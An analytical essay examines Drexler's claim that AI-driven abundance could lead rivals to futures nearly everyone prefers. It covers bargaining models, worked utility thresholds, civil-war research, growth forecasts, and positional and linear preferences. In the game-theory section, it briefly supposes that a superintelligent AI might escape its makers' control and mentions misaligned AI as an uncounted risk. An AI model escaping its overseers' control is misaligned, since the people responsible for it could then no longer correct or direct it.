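# Whether AI-enabled coordination can reach outcomes that nearly everyone prefers

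## The claim and the ideas needed to state it

The engineer Eric Drexler calls a future "Paretotopian" if almost everyone would prefer it to the present. The word combines "utopia" with the name of the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto. Economists call a change a Pareto improvement if it helps somebody and harms nobody. Drexler claims that advanced AI could make Paretotopian futures achievable, and that rivals who saw this in time would have less to fight over and more to gain from working together. The rivals are AI-enabled actors, meaning people, companies, states and other groups that use advanced AI to plan, produce, negotiate or defend themselves. The claim does not require them to like one another or share values.

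### Drexler's argument, 2018 to 2026

Drexler (2018) first presented the argument, in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, at a London conference of effective altruists. He began with the usual reason for pessimism, which is that resources are limited at any given time, so whatever one party takes is unavailable to others. Modest growth changes this little. If the total grows by half and one of two equal parties seizes 90 per cent of it, the other ends up far poorer than before. But if the total grows a thousandfold, even a party left with a tenth is far richer than before. A party that tries to take everything then gains little more that it would value, and it risks a fight it could lose. Drexler concluded that each party does best to aim for a division the others will consider reasonably fair.

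In his example, AI ends poverty but wealth remains unequal, with billionaires building starships while the poorest have only orbital spacecraft. He acknowledged that wealth frightens other people when its owner can use it against them, and he hoped that military and security systems useful only for defence would address this. He also expected politics to lag behind technology, so he wanted unofficial experts to draft agreements in advance that governments could adopt once events had discredited their old assumptions.

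Drexler published a written version, *Paretotopian goal alignment*, on 13 August 2024. In it, he defines Paretotopian outcomes as accessible futures in which "(almost) everyone is better off, and (almost) no one is worse off" than in the current state. He concedes that a model of resources captures only one aspect of conflict, and that the value people place on power over others remains a problem. On security, he concludes that defence can hold even between actors with very unequal resources, but he leaves the argument for another occasion.

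In May 2025 Drexler added, in his online essay series *AI Prospects*, that the uncertainties of an AI race make it unwise to bet on winning one, and that strategic pressure can push reluctant parties into arrangements that benefit them. *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, his January 2026 synthesis of the series, gives security a much larger role. Drexler now writes that abundance addresses the motive for conflict but not security, so rivals also need defences that work and ways to verify that nobody is preparing to strike. He notes that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, selected and summarised the core of the series, and that he steered and edited the result. Some readers, commenting under the sympathetic guide *How and why to read Drexler on AI*, complained that they found large metaphors instead of mechanisms. That is a fair criticism of the synthesis as an argument, though the synthesis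 does show how his earlier essays depend on one another.

The argument has five steps. First, AI makes total resources much larger, which weakens the motive to fight over shares. Second, rivals can make themselves secure without threatening each other. Third, they can find bargains and settle on one. Fourth, the bargains last. Fifth, the gains reach nearly everyone, including people who took no part in the bargaining. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a 2026 survey of hopeful scenarios for the time after artificial general intelligence, groups Drexler's idea with work by others on making bargaining easier and on coalitions that can defend themselves. In its account, abundance makes cooperation attractive, coordination tools make it feasible, and strong defences make it durable. The survey lists distribution among the gaps, because a bargain between unequal parties can be efficient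 but unfair.

### An example with two parties

Suppose states A and B each have an income of 10, and together they could build something that raises their joint income from 20 to 30. If they settle on 14 for A and 16 for B, both are better off. This is a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one party better off and no party worse off. A split of 9 and 21 has the same total but is not a Pareto improvement, because A loses 1, even though B gains 11. Since the test doesn't require weighing one party's gain against another's loss, people who disagree about how to weigh them can all accept it.

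Now suppose that they mismanage the project and end up with 13 each, when both could have had 15. The Pareto frontier is the set of outcomes from which no party can gain without another losing. Here it consists of every way of dividing the full 30, including 30 for A and nothing for B. An outcome on the frontier wastes nothing, but it may still be a division that no sensible government would accept.

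Which agreements A and B would sign depends on what happens if they don't sign. Suppose they would then compete, and the contest would destroy much of the 30 at stake, leaving 18 for the winner and nothing for the loser. At even odds, each can expect 9 on average. If they care only about that average, 9 each is their disagreement point, meaning what each party gets if they reach no agreement. Both prefer any split that gives A more than 9 and less than 21 to the disagreement point, and these splits make up the bargaining range.

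### How two parties can miss an outcome they both prefer

Even when the bargaining range is wide, the parties may end up outside it. Game theorists use two small models to show why. In each, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect, and neither can make a binding commitment. The table gives A's payoff first, then B's; higher is better.

| A's choice | B's choice | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
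|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| Cooperate | Defect | 1, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 4, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Defect | Defect | 2, 2 | 3, 3 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, A does better by defecting whatever B does. A gets 4 instead of 3 if B cooperates, and 2 instead of 1 if B defects. The same is true for B, so both defect and get 2, though both would prefer the 3 they would get from mutual cooperation. Neither can reach that outcome alone, since a player who cooperates while the other defects gets 1. Moving one after the other does not help either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) illustrates this with David Hume's two farmers, whose corn ripens on different days. Both would gain by helping each other. But the farmer who gets help first would have no reason to return it. The other knows this, so he doesn't help, and both lose their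 harvests.

The stag hunt looks similar but is much easier to solve. Two hunters can catch a stag together, worth 4 to each, or each can catch a hare alone, worth 3. A hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing. If A is sure that B will hunt the stag, A wants to hunt it too, so neither has any reason to abandon mutual cooperation once they have it. The only obstacle is doubt about what the other will do. If A thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that B will hunt the stag, hunting it is worth 2 to A on average, while the hare is a safe 3. A needs to be more than 75 per cent sure of B for the stag to be the better choice. Here, taking turns does solve the problem, because once the first hunter sets out after the stag, the second follows.

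Players in a stag hunt need only reassurance that the others will cooperate, but a prisoner's dilemma first requires a change in payoffs, such as a penalty that cuts the lone defector's payoff from 4 to 2. That penalty turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, so reassurance is then enough.

Writers on AI disagree about which game rivals are playing. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios built on classic games, treats races for capability as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) also models the arms race as a prisoner's dilemma: each side values its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's, so whoever pauses alone loses ground. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues instead that a race to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, is a stag hunt. In its account, racing makes sense only if the winner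 gains a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all others. But an AI that powerful is also the kind most likely to provoke a pre-emptive attack or escape its makers' control. If those dangers are bad enough, a state would rather hold back as long as its rival does too.

There may also be no jointly better outcome. In the game behind *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), each player gets 2 in a round where both act unsafely and 1 in a round where both act safely, so on those numbers alone neither should want mutual safety. But unsafe play also builds up a private risk. Before counting that risk, the expected payoffs for the whole race are 68 for mutual unsafe play and 59 for mutual safety, so safety is better once the accumulated risk exceeds 1 − 59/68, or about 13 per cent. Under the formula in *Some Simple Economics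 of AGI*, two equally capable rivals also score higher when both race, provided each subtracts less than the other's full capability. Restraint becomes the better joint outcome only when one adds the danger of misaligned AI, which the formula leaves out. How a game is classified therefore depends on what its author chose to count, and none of these models measures what governments or companies actually want.

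### Why "nearly all"

Drexler's claim needs the word "almost". Suppose a hundred people would all gain from some change. Now add one more person, whose preferences are the exact reverse of those of one member of the group, Ann. Any change that makes Ann better off makes him worse off, and vice versa, so the only Pareto improvements left are changes to which both are indifferent. The change that would benefit the original hundred is no longer a Pareto improvement, because this one "consensus spoiler" would lose from it.

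It doesn't follow that the hundred should stay put. Stopping a murderer who wants more deaths is not a Pareto improvement, but few people would conclude that we should let him carry on. The Pareto test identifies some changes that nobody has grounds to resist, but it doesn't settle whether any other change should be made. Among eight billion people, somebody will always lose by any change, so a claim about literally everyone would be false from the start. The person who objects need not be unusual. A ruler who wants to stay above his neighbours has preferences that conflict with theirs on at least one matter, and no amount of growth in the total removes that conflict.

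The looser standard still allows many people to lose. One per cent of humanity is about 80 million people, and "nearly all" does not settle which people may lose, how much they may lose, or whether the winners owe them compensation. It is also unclear whether the standard counts people or states. This matters because nearly every state could prefer an outcome that leaves large minorities inside those states worse off.

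### Better than what, and judged when

How we judge an outcome also depends on its baseline, the situation we compare it with. A split of 9.5 for A and 20.5 for B leaves A worse off than today's 10 but better off than the disagreement point of 9, so A would be wise to sign. Now suppose each government believes it has a 90 per cent chance of winning the contest. These beliefs cannot both be right, but the governments will act on them. Each expects 16.2 from refusing, which adds up to 32.4, so no division of 30 can satisfy both.

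Another drawback of a "no agreement" baseline is that the parties can manipulate it. If A acquires the means to wreck B's economy, B's disagreement point might fall from 9 to 3, and B would then accept a share of 4. Both sides prefer that bargain to a breakdown, but B loses more than half of what it has today, and most of us would call it extortion.

Drexler's definition takes the current state as its baseline, which rules out deals of that sort for almost everyone. His argument about incentives instead compares sharing the gains with fighting over them. In a note to the 2024 article, he writes that great technological capability will disrupt human affairs in every scenario, and that whether any realistic future taken as a whole is preferable to the present is "in practice a moot point". If he is right, parties can't choose to keep the present and will have to choose between futures. A person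 could then sensibly support a future that is worse for her than the present because the other available futures are worse still. That may be enough to get rivals to cooperate, but it is a weaker result than one that meets Drexler's definition.

Whether everyone prefers a deal can also depend on whether they judge it before or after they know the result. Suppose that A and B agree to toss a coin, with 24 for the winner and 6 for the loser. Beforehand each expects 15 on average, and if the average is what they care about, both prefer the toss to today's 10. Afterwards the loser has 6 and wishes it had never agreed. A bargain over an uncertain technology is somewhat similar, since nobody knows in advance which country or trade it will favour. Drexler uses the earlier viewpoint. His case rests on decision-makers who consider one large step from their present position, and he says that a series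 of small decisions is different.

### Existence, choice and duration

Three questions are easily confused here: whether an outcome exists that nearly all parties prefer to the baseline, whether they would choose it, and whether it would last. The prisoner's dilemma shows that parties can fail to choose an outcome they all prefer. Even a bargain that everyone freely chose can collapse when one party grows strong enough to do without it. The size and distribution of the gains mainly affect whether such an outcome exists. Security and the means of reaching agreement affect whether the parties choose it, and security also affects whether it lasts.

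Drexler doesn't estimate the odds of success. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he assumes success and works back to what it would require, a method he calls conditional analysis. This is a reasonable way to find out whether a good option exists, but it leaves open how likely anyone is to take it. According to *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, most hopeful accounts of the future share this gap. They describe a stable final arrangement but include little about the years before it, when AI is already powerful, the tools for coordination are unfinished, and the parties may compete one last time for advantage.

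A future can also be much better than today for nearly everyone and still fall far short of the best one available. In *Better Futures*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2025) calls a near-best future "eutopia" and treats it as fragile. He considers the idea that a future's value is the product of several factors. If there were five, a future that achieved half of what was possible on each would have about 3 per cent of the value it could have had. Its inhabitants might still be richer, safer and freer than anyone alive now. Drexler compares the future only with the present, so his claim could be true of a future that MacAskill would count as a great loss.

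## How a much larger total changes the incentive to fight

Drexler bases his case for restraint on a small model in which two actors divide a stock of resources, which he presents in diagrams in his 2024 article, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*. He doesn't calculate how sure of victory an actor would have to be for a fight to make sense, but this can be calculated from his assumptions. The thresholds and growth times below are new calculations from published assumptions and should not be attributed to Drexler or the economists cited here.

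### The model in numbers

In a simple model, actors A and B each hold half of a total of 1. An actor's utility, or how much it values an outcome, is the logarithm of what it holds. Utility therefore rises by the same amount each time holdings double, so going from $100,000 to $200,000 adds as much utility as going from $100 million to $200 million. This is one form of diminishing utility, in which each further unit of resources is worth less to its owner than the one before. The total then grows by a factor G. A can accept half of the new total, or it can try to seize 90 per cent and leave B with 10 per cent.

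A successful grab leaves B with 0.1 × G, which is less than it has today if the total has grown less than fivefold. B loses 70 per cent of its current holding at G = 1.5, but has 200 times as much as today at G = 1,000.

If the total grows by a factor of G, an equal split raises A's utility by ln G, where ln is the natural logarithm. Taking 90 per cent instead of 50 adds a further ln 1.8, or 0.59, whatever the value of G. When the total grows by half, the equal split is worth only 0.41 to A, so a successful grab more than doubles A's gain. When the total grows a thousandfold, the equal split is worth 6.91, and the grab adds about 9 per cent to that. Drexler describes this by saying that the difference between half and nine-tenths becomes relatively small. It is small relative to the growing gain that A can get from an equal split without a fight.

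### How likely victory must be

Suppose that a failed grab returns A to the 0.5 it holds today, as it would if the fight cost A its whole share of the growth. If p is the chance of success, A does better to fight only if

p × ln(0.9G) + (1 − p) × ln(0.5) > ln(0.5G),

which simplifies to p > ln G / ln(1.8G). The table gives this threshold in its second column. The third column repeats the exercise for an actor with linear preferences, to whom twice the resources are always worth twice as much. The last column changes what happens to a loser.

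| Growth of the total | Logarithmic utility, failure returns A to today's holding | Linear preferences, failure returns A to today's holding | Logarithmic utility, failure leaves A a tenth of the larger total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 41% | 29% | 73% |
| 5-fold | 73% | 50% | 73% |
| 10-fold | 80% | 53% | 73% |
| 1,000-fold | 92% | 56% | 73% |

The second column supports Drexler. With growth of 50 per cent, A should fight even if it thinks it is more likely to lose than win. With thousandfold growth, it should hold back unless it is at least 92 per cent sure of winning. The same calculation applies if A is certain to beat B but the fight may wreck the growth for everyone. A should then accept up to a 59 per cent risk of wrecking it when the total would grow by half, but only an 8 per cent risk when it would grow a thousandfold.

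Harsher penalties for failure make little difference once growth is very large. If a failed grab leaves A with a tenth of today's holding, the threshold at 1.5-fold growth doubles to 82 per cent, but the threshold at thousandfold growth rises only from 92 to 94 per cent. At that level of growth, A is deterred almost entirely by the future gains it would forfeit. The exception is a failure that would destroy A. The logarithm falls without limit as holdings approach zero, so under the formula A would never accept any risk of destruction, however small. Governments do take such risks, so the model is a poor guide when destruction is possible.

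An actor with linear preferences values the billionth unit of resources as much as the first. For such an actor, the threshold never rises above 56 per cent, however large the growth, so Drexler's argument applies only weakly to them.

### When the size of the total drops out

The thresholds in the second column depend on the assumption that a loser gets none of the growth. That fits a war that destroys the factories and data centres, or one that breaks out before anybody has built them. It doesn't fit a quick seizure of assets that already exist. The loser of such a contest might simply get what the winner leaves, which is a tenth of the larger total. A should then fight if

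p × ln(0.9G) + (1 − p) × ln(0.1G) > ln(0.5G).

Because the chances of winning and losing add up to one, ln G appears once on each side and cancels, leaving p > ln 5 / ln 9, or about 73 per cent. This threshold is the same whether the total grows by 50 per cent, grows a thousandfold, or doesn't grow at all. Under logarithmic utility only ratios matter to the choice, and a nine-to-one division has the same ratios at any size. After thousandfold growth, losing is more comfortable because the loser has two hundred times what it has today, but this exactly offsets the greater comfort of peace.

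If war destroys a fixed proportion of the total, growth still doesn't affect the incentive to fight. A war that destroys a fifth of the total raises the threshold for fighting to 83 per cent, however large the total is. A war that destroys more than four-ninths leaves even the winner with less than an equal split would have given it, so no odds justify fighting. Destructive weapons can keep the peace in this way, equally well with or without growth.

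Growth also deters fighting if a fight would endanger the growth. Drexler seems to have this in mind when he argues that greed brings risk, and it is realistic in some cases. For example, an expansion that relies on a rival's chips, minerals or research would not survive a war with that rival. An AI boom may or may not depend on both sides in this way, and abundance doesn't determine which.

Growth also reduces the incentive to fight if wants can be satiated. Suppose A has no use for more than 50 units. A tenth of a total that has grown a thousandfold already gives it 100, so victory adds nothing it wants, and even the smallest loss from fighting would deter it. *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* lists satiable desires among the forces that favour cooperation, along with information goods, which one person can use without depriving another. It treats them as additional factors, but much of the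 argument for cooperation depends on them once a loser can expect a fixed share of the larger total.

In his 2018 talk, Drexler predicted that fighting over resources in the South China Sea would come to look absurd because a future of great abundance would make them not worth fighting over. Under the utility function he chose, this holds only for a government that already has as much as it wants or that would forfeit the new abundance by going to war. A government with logarithmic utility that could take the sea with little loss would have the same reason to take it as before.

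### How fast extra resources lose their value

The logarithm is a convenient assumption that Drexler adopts for illustration. It has some support for individuals, since surveys commonly find that life satisfaction rises by roughly the same amount each time income doubles. But these surveys cover private individuals within today's range of incomes, which is far from the case of a cabinet or board of directors deciding whether to share a thousandfold expansion.

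Suppose utility flattens faster, so that each doubling is worth half as much as the one before. If failure returns A to its present holding, the threshold becomes 53 per cent at 1.5-fold growth and more than 99.9 per cent at a thousandfold. If the loser instead keeps a tenth of the larger total, the threshold is 90 per cent, again whatever the size of the total. Faster flattening makes actors more cautious, but it does not by itself make the threshold depend on the size of the total.

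A larger total does affect how strongly losses not measured in resources, such as soldiers' deaths, deter war. On the steeper utility curve, the extra value of winning is several hundred times smaller after thousandfold growth than after 50% growth. The value placed on a life need not shrink with it, so a number of deaths too small to deter poorer rivals from war could deter richer ones. With logarithmic utility, the extra value of winning doesn't shrink, so the same number of deaths deters rivals no more than before.

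A similar distinction affects an argument that *Some Simple Economics of AGI* draws from a 2024 paper by the economist Charles Jones. The argument is that under standard assumptions of diminishing utility, the benefit of explosive growth is finite and so cannot make up for even a fractional chance of existential catastrophe. This would give rivals a powerful reason not to gamble. But it requires a ceiling on utility, and logarithmic utility has none. Even with a ceiling, a sufficiently small risk would be worth taking. To support restraint, the argument needs utility to flatten faster than Drexler's model assumes.

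### The view from today and the single decision

Drexler saw part of this difficulty. In a note to the 2024 article, he imagines a person with $100,000 a year for personal consumption, and compares the difference between staying there and rising to $200,000 with the difference between receiving $100 million and $200 million. Under logarithmic utility, the two differences have equal value. Drexler expects most people to care far more about the first, and concludes that the value of a difference depends on a person's circumstances when she considers it. From today's position, half of a vast total looks much the same as nine-tenths of it.

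This is plausible, though he offers it as an observation about people and cites no experiment. But if every outcome above $100 million looks the same to A today, A has little to gain from winning a contest and also little to fear from losing one that leaves it with a tenth. Restraint then depends, as before, on whether a fight would bring death, ruin or the loss of the growth.

An actor that finds greed pointless before the expansion may find it attractive afterwards, because its starting point will have changed. Once A holds 500 and could take enough to hold 900, Drexler's own reasoning implies that A will judge the difference from 500 and see a chance to nearly double its wealth.

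Drexler's case therefore rests on one large decision. A footnote in *Framework for a Hypercapable World* limits the result to logarithmic utility, greatly expanded gains and "a single, large move", and the last condition matters a great deal. A thousandfold expansion is about ten doublings. If A has an opportunity to grab at each doubling, and loses only the growth from that step if it fails, the threshold is 54 per cent every time, well short of 92 per cent. If each step is instead a year of growth at 3.5 per cent, which Drexler gives as the typical pace of the world economy, the threshold is about 6 per cent.

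These low figures exaggerate the danger, since a failed attack on a rival usually costs more than a year's growth, and a leader who looks ahead will also count the later growth that a war would put at risk. But the figures do show that restraint requires leaders to expect the whole expansion, believe that fighting now would forfeit it, and give that distant loss its full weight. A government that reviews its position at every budget and sees AI's benefits arrive in instalments is not in the situation Drexler's diagrams show. Even leaders who take the long view may suspect that their rivals don't.

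### What research on civil war adds

Economists who study conflict have found the same cancelling effect. In many of their models, war happens when bargaining breaks down, and *Mutual Fears and Civil War* (Padró i Miquel and Chassang) points out that in such models a bigger prize increases the incentive to fight. In *Economic shocks and civil war*, Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2009) used a formal model to test an explanation popular among less formal writers, that poor countries have more civil wars because their people have little to lose. They found that it fails to explain why poor countries are more prone to war, but it does explain why wars follow sudden falls in income. In a permanently poor country, rebels have less to lose by fighting but also less to win. In a bad year, they give up less by fighting now, while control of the country will still be worth having when the economy recovers.

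The raw correlation between wealth and peace is nonetheless strong. In *Conflict and Development*, Esteban and Ray (2016) call the negative correlation between income per head and civil war perhaps the most important finding in the literature. They reproduce a study of 1945 to 1999 in which countries with $1,000 less income per head had 41 per cent higher odds of a civil war starting in a given year. They warn against reading this as cause and effect. War makes countries poor, outside support for a dictator can produce both poverty and conflict, and rich states may be better at containing rebels who are just as discontented as those in poor states.

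One explanation is that growth can raise conflict by giving people more to fight over, or lower it by increasing what they give up by fighting. On this account, which effect is stronger depends on how unevenly the growth falls across sectors and groups. In one study, oil exporters had more than twice the odds of civil war of otherwise similar countries. A larger prize is one possible reason, although oil wealth may also go with weak government. AI may similarly raise the risk of conflict if its gains come mostly from assets that an attacker can seize and run. The risk is lower if the gains depend on the continued work of people who would stop working in a war.

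*Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict* (Satyanath, Miguel and Sergenti, 2004) is the best-known attempt to isolate the effect of growth on conflict. It used variation in rainfall across 41 African countries between 1981 and 1999 as a source of changes in growth that conflict could not have caused. It found that a fall in growth of five percentage points raised the likelihood of conflict in the following year by half. *Economic Shocks and Conflict*, a later paper on commodity prices, argues that the evidence is much less certain, because researchers had not adequately checked the most widely cited results for robustness and studies finding no effect commonly go unpublished. It finds weak evidence that economic shocks affect the intensity of a conflict, as opposed to whether it starts.

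This evidence concerns fighting within countries and modest changes in income, so it does not test whether two nuclear powers would share a thousandfold increase in wealth. It does give some reason to worry that sudden losses during the transition to abundance could cause more fighting than the prospect of later wealth prevents.

### How large the growth might be, and how soon

Once the total has grown fivefold, one side can take 90 per cent of it without lowering its rival's present standard of living. Drexler's illustration uses thousandfold growth. Few economists expect AI to deliver either soon. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work on AI in industry or policy, 38 forecasters with a proven record and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The typical forecast for the United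 States was growth of about 2.5 per cent a year up to 2030, slightly above official projections.

Karger and colleagues also asked for forecasts assuming that AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. In that scenario, the median economist expected growth of 3.5 per cent a year in 2045–49 (range 1 to 7 per cent), and the median AI expert expected 5.3 per cent (range 2.3 to 9.3 per cent). At a steady 3.5 per cent, an economy takes about 47 years to grow fivefold and 200 years to grow a thousandfold. At 5.3 per cent, it takes about 31 years and 134 years. Since these forecasts already assume very capable AI, faster technical progress would not by itself refute them. They found that the experts disagreed about 2050 mainly over what such AI would do to the economy, and much less over how quickly it would arrive.

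Sceptics expect even smaller gains. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* reports the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that, over ten years, AI will raise total factor productivity (the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital) by no more than 0.66 per cent, and by less than 0.53 per cent after allowing for tasks that are hard for AI to learn. Karger and colleagues cite another projection in which AI adds just 3.7 per cent to American output by 2075. If a war put only gains this small at risk, the prospect of losing them would deter hardly anyone.

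One reason for low estimates is that production has weak links. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), a preliminary paper, models an economy in which every task is essential and an abundance of one only partly makes up for a shortage of another. Even if machines did a third of the economy's work with infinite productivity, total output would rise by less than a fifth, because the other two-thirds would limit it. Infinite productivity in 95 per cent of tasks would raise output about 3.6-fold, still short of fivefold. That calculation leaves out the movement of workers from automated tasks into the remaining ones, which would raise the figure.

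Jones and Tonetti simulate two futures. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation across private business, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 per cent higher than they would be without the acceleration. If machines throughout the economy instead improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 per cent by 2040, and incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always require people. Infinite income is a sign that the model has broken down, but the contrast shows how much depends on whether machines can do the last few tasks. A thousandfold expansion within one political lifetime is conceivable if machines can take over every essential task, but otherwise very unlikely.

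Writers who expect an explosion start from research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) asks whether AI systems that do AI research would improve fast enough to outpace the growing difficulty of finding further improvements. Using estimates from three subfields, it calculates that full automation could make AI progress ten times faster within about a year and a half if nothing else slowed it. It adds that productivity gains had not yet reached the level needed to trigger this, though newer systems were probably close. Faster AI progress does not by itself produce more steel, housing or energy. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI could drive progress in robotics until machines build more machines with little human labour, though this is still a forecast. It also argues that the resulting physical expansion could be large even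 if GDP failed to reflect it. Slow-growing sectors take up a rising share of measured GDP, and statisticians struggle to value new products. Drexler's model is about resources, so physical output may be a better measure for his purposes.

The order of events matters as well as the size of the gains. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that weak links delay the large benefits of AI but may bring its dangers forward. Large gains require machines to take over nearly every task, while an attacker can do great harm by breaking one important link, such as by using an AI that excels at software to hack the financial system. If so, rivals would be able to cripple one another's economies well before either had become many times richer, and they would still be relying on a forecast of those gains when deciding whether to fight.

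## Preferences that more resources do not satisfy

Drexler's argument works best for people whose wants can be fully met. Some people want things that growth can't supply to everyone, such as all the matter there is, a higher rank than a rival, power over others, or an enemy's defeat.

### Wanting as much as possible

The usual example of someone with linear preferences is a total utilitarian, who judges a future by the sum of well-being in it and so wants to fill as much of the universe as possible with happy lives. A second galaxy is worth as much to them as the first because it can support as many of those lives. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill for the research organisation Forethought, adds selfish examples. A person might think 2,000 years of bliss twice as good as 1,000, want as many blissful copies of themselves as possible, or collect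 galaxies just to own them.

Growth makes people who want every galaxy better off, so it is easy to find futures they prefer to the present. But they want the other half of the total just as much as before, so they would still fight for it at close to even odds. Drexler's points about diminishing utility and satiable desires don't apply to them, and he has no separate answer.

He could reply that hardly anybody has such wants. Moorhouse and MacAskill agree that such wants are very unusual today, but argue that they may become more common because people spend first on wants that are quickly satisfied, and then on whatever is left. If advanced AI makes decision-makers millions of times richer, nearly all their spending will go to the wants that are slowest to be satisfied.

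In a utility function from Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), a person values ordinary consumption at the square root of the dollars spent on it, and simulated copies of herself at 0.025 per dollar. She spends her first $400 on consumption. At that point, another dollar of consumption is worth 1/(2√400), or 0.025, the same as a dollar spent on copies, so she spends every further dollar on copies. With $500 she spends a fifth of her money on copies, and with $10,000 she spends 96 per cent. The figures are arbitrary, but whenever someone has both a quickly satisfied want and one whose value rises in proportion to spending, the second takes up most of her spending once she has enough money.

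The timing of a bargain therefore matters. If people like her bargain while they are still fairly poor, they can get most of what they want from goods that satisfy them quickly. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that once people are very rich, only the linear wants remain, and those are much harder to satisfy. Abundance would then make compromise harder, which is nearly the opposite of what Drexler expects.

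It is also possible that the extra money would go to altruism, since the wish to help others fades more slowly than the wish for comfort. The two authors doubt this. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a 5 per cent return. They give away about $50 billion a year, or 6 per cent of that return. The authors admit that this is weak evidence about people a million times richer, but it doesn't suggest that generosity automatically rises with wealth.

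### Wanting to be ahead

A positional good is one whose worth depends on having more of it than others. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine somebody who wants more galaxy-sized art installations than a rival has. A more familiar example is a good address. The Economist's *If AI advances mean machines can do the work, what’s left* predicts that positional goods will survive superintelligence and that land will stay scarce. If people remained on Earth, housing could absorb much of their vast new wealth, as it does in rich countries now.

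Two rivals cannot both be in first place, however much the economy grows. Drexler answers with his starship example, in which everyone grows rich and nobody's rank changes. This is a good answer for people who are afraid of losing their place, because even someone who cared only about rank would be no worse off than today. But it offers nothing to a company or state that intends to overtake the one above it. In his 2024 article, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler claims only that abundance eases the problem "to some degree".

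We can estimate how much rivalry weakens Drexler's argument by adding it to his model. Suppose A's utility is the logarithm of its own holdings minus s times the logarithm of B's. A is indifferent to B's holdings when s is zero, as Drexler assumes, and cares only about the ratio between their holdings when s is 1. If the total grows a thousandfold and s is one half, an equal split raises A's utility by 3.45, compared with 6.91 when s is zero, because B's gain cancels half of A's. Taking 90 per cent instead of 50 adds another 1.39, compared with 0.59 when s is zero, because A also benefits from B having less. The extra gain from a successful grab therefore rises from about 9 per cent of the gain from sharing to about 40 per cent. At s = 1, A gains nothing from an equal split, however large the growth. Nobody has measured s for a government, but even values well below 1 would seriously weaken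 the argument.

### Wanting power, or an enemy's defeat

Drexler treats power over others as harder to deal with than rank. In the 2018 talk *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, he said that reducing oppression while preserving people's relative status is more challenging than ending poverty while preserving their relative wealth. His partial answer, in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, is again good defences, which would make inequality easier to live with.

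That should help with a ruler who wants power as protection, since he may need less of it once he is safe. It doesn't help with one who enjoys domination, because protecting his subjects takes away what he wants. He might accept a technological substitute for human subjects. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention digital minds that people could design to serve willingly and never complain. But the bargain would then be good for everyone only if the digital minds' interests were safe too, or didn't count.

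Hatred is worse still. A party that cares more about its enemy's losses than its own gains has an s greater than 1 in the formula above, so equal growth makes it worse off by its own standards. If both sides feel this way, each would prefer both to become equally poorer. People who have lost relatives in a war may feel this way about the other side without being sadists.

In a note to *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler traces war back to competition for land and other resources, but concedes that religion, ethnicity and grievance have since become causes of war in their own right. Even if competition for resources vanished, he writes, its effects would "persist indefinitely". He proposes no remedy. Forethought, however, thinks most people's values are not directly opposed. That is probably true most of the time, though a few hostile leaders may be enough to start a war.

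### Trading between different values

People whose values differ but are not exact opposites can often make a moral trade, an exchange that each thinks makes the world better. Suppose one person cares a lot about recycling and another about litter. If the first agrees to stop littering and the second to start recycling, both will think the world has improved.

In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Brian Tomasik made an early case for such bargains between groups competing to control the future. He imagines deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild ecosystems with the suffering in them, and animal welfarists, who would destroy most habitats to end that suffering. They are racing to build the first artificial general intelligence, and the winner will decide what happens to the ecosystems. If each side has a 50 per cent chance of winning, and values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, each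 has an expected value of 50.

They could instead agree to remove 60 per cent of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists would miss least, such as insects that larger animals don't depend on. They could keep some animals of every species and replace others with robots or simulations that don't suffer. If the ecologists consider this 60 per cent as good as victory, each side gets 60 for certain instead of an expected 50. Both sides gain because they care about different animals to different degrees. If their preferences were exactly opposed on every animal, no deal could give both more than 50.

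The bargain depends on power as well as on values. A side with an 80 per cent chance of winning expects 80 from the contest, so it would turn down the offer of 60. Tomasik accepts that compromises favour the strong and sees no way to avoid this. He adds that a small movement that expects to grow should not settle too early.

Tomasik also describes an agent that would refuse an equal split if it had an even chance of getting everything. Suppose it thinks the value of a happy brain rises with the square of its size. Half of all matter would then give it a quarter of the possible value, while the gamble would be worth half on average. It would want about 71 per cent of all matter before it gave up the gamble. He thinks such agents are rare. Sacred values, such as a claim to a holy place, are a more common obstacle. Offers of money can make people less willing to give up these values, though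 they may exchange one sacred value for another.

If moral trade is so beneficial, one would expect to see more of it. In 2008 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that charities on opposite sides of the gun control debate take some of the money that would otherwise cancel out and give it to a cause both support. Tomasik had not heard of any organisation that does this. He suggests that each side may overrate its own effectiveness, and that donors may give partly to show which side they are on. AI could make the arrangement easier, but it wouldn't help much if donors want to fight the other side.

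### The Milky Way and the other galaxies

Moorhouse and MacAskill apply moral trade to the division of the reachable galaxies. In their example, most people have ordinary moral views, on which a flourishing civilisation in the Milky Way would achieve almost everything worth having. A minority are total utilitarians, who want as much well-being as possible and don't care where it is. The majority takes the Milky Way, and the minority takes every other reachable galaxy.

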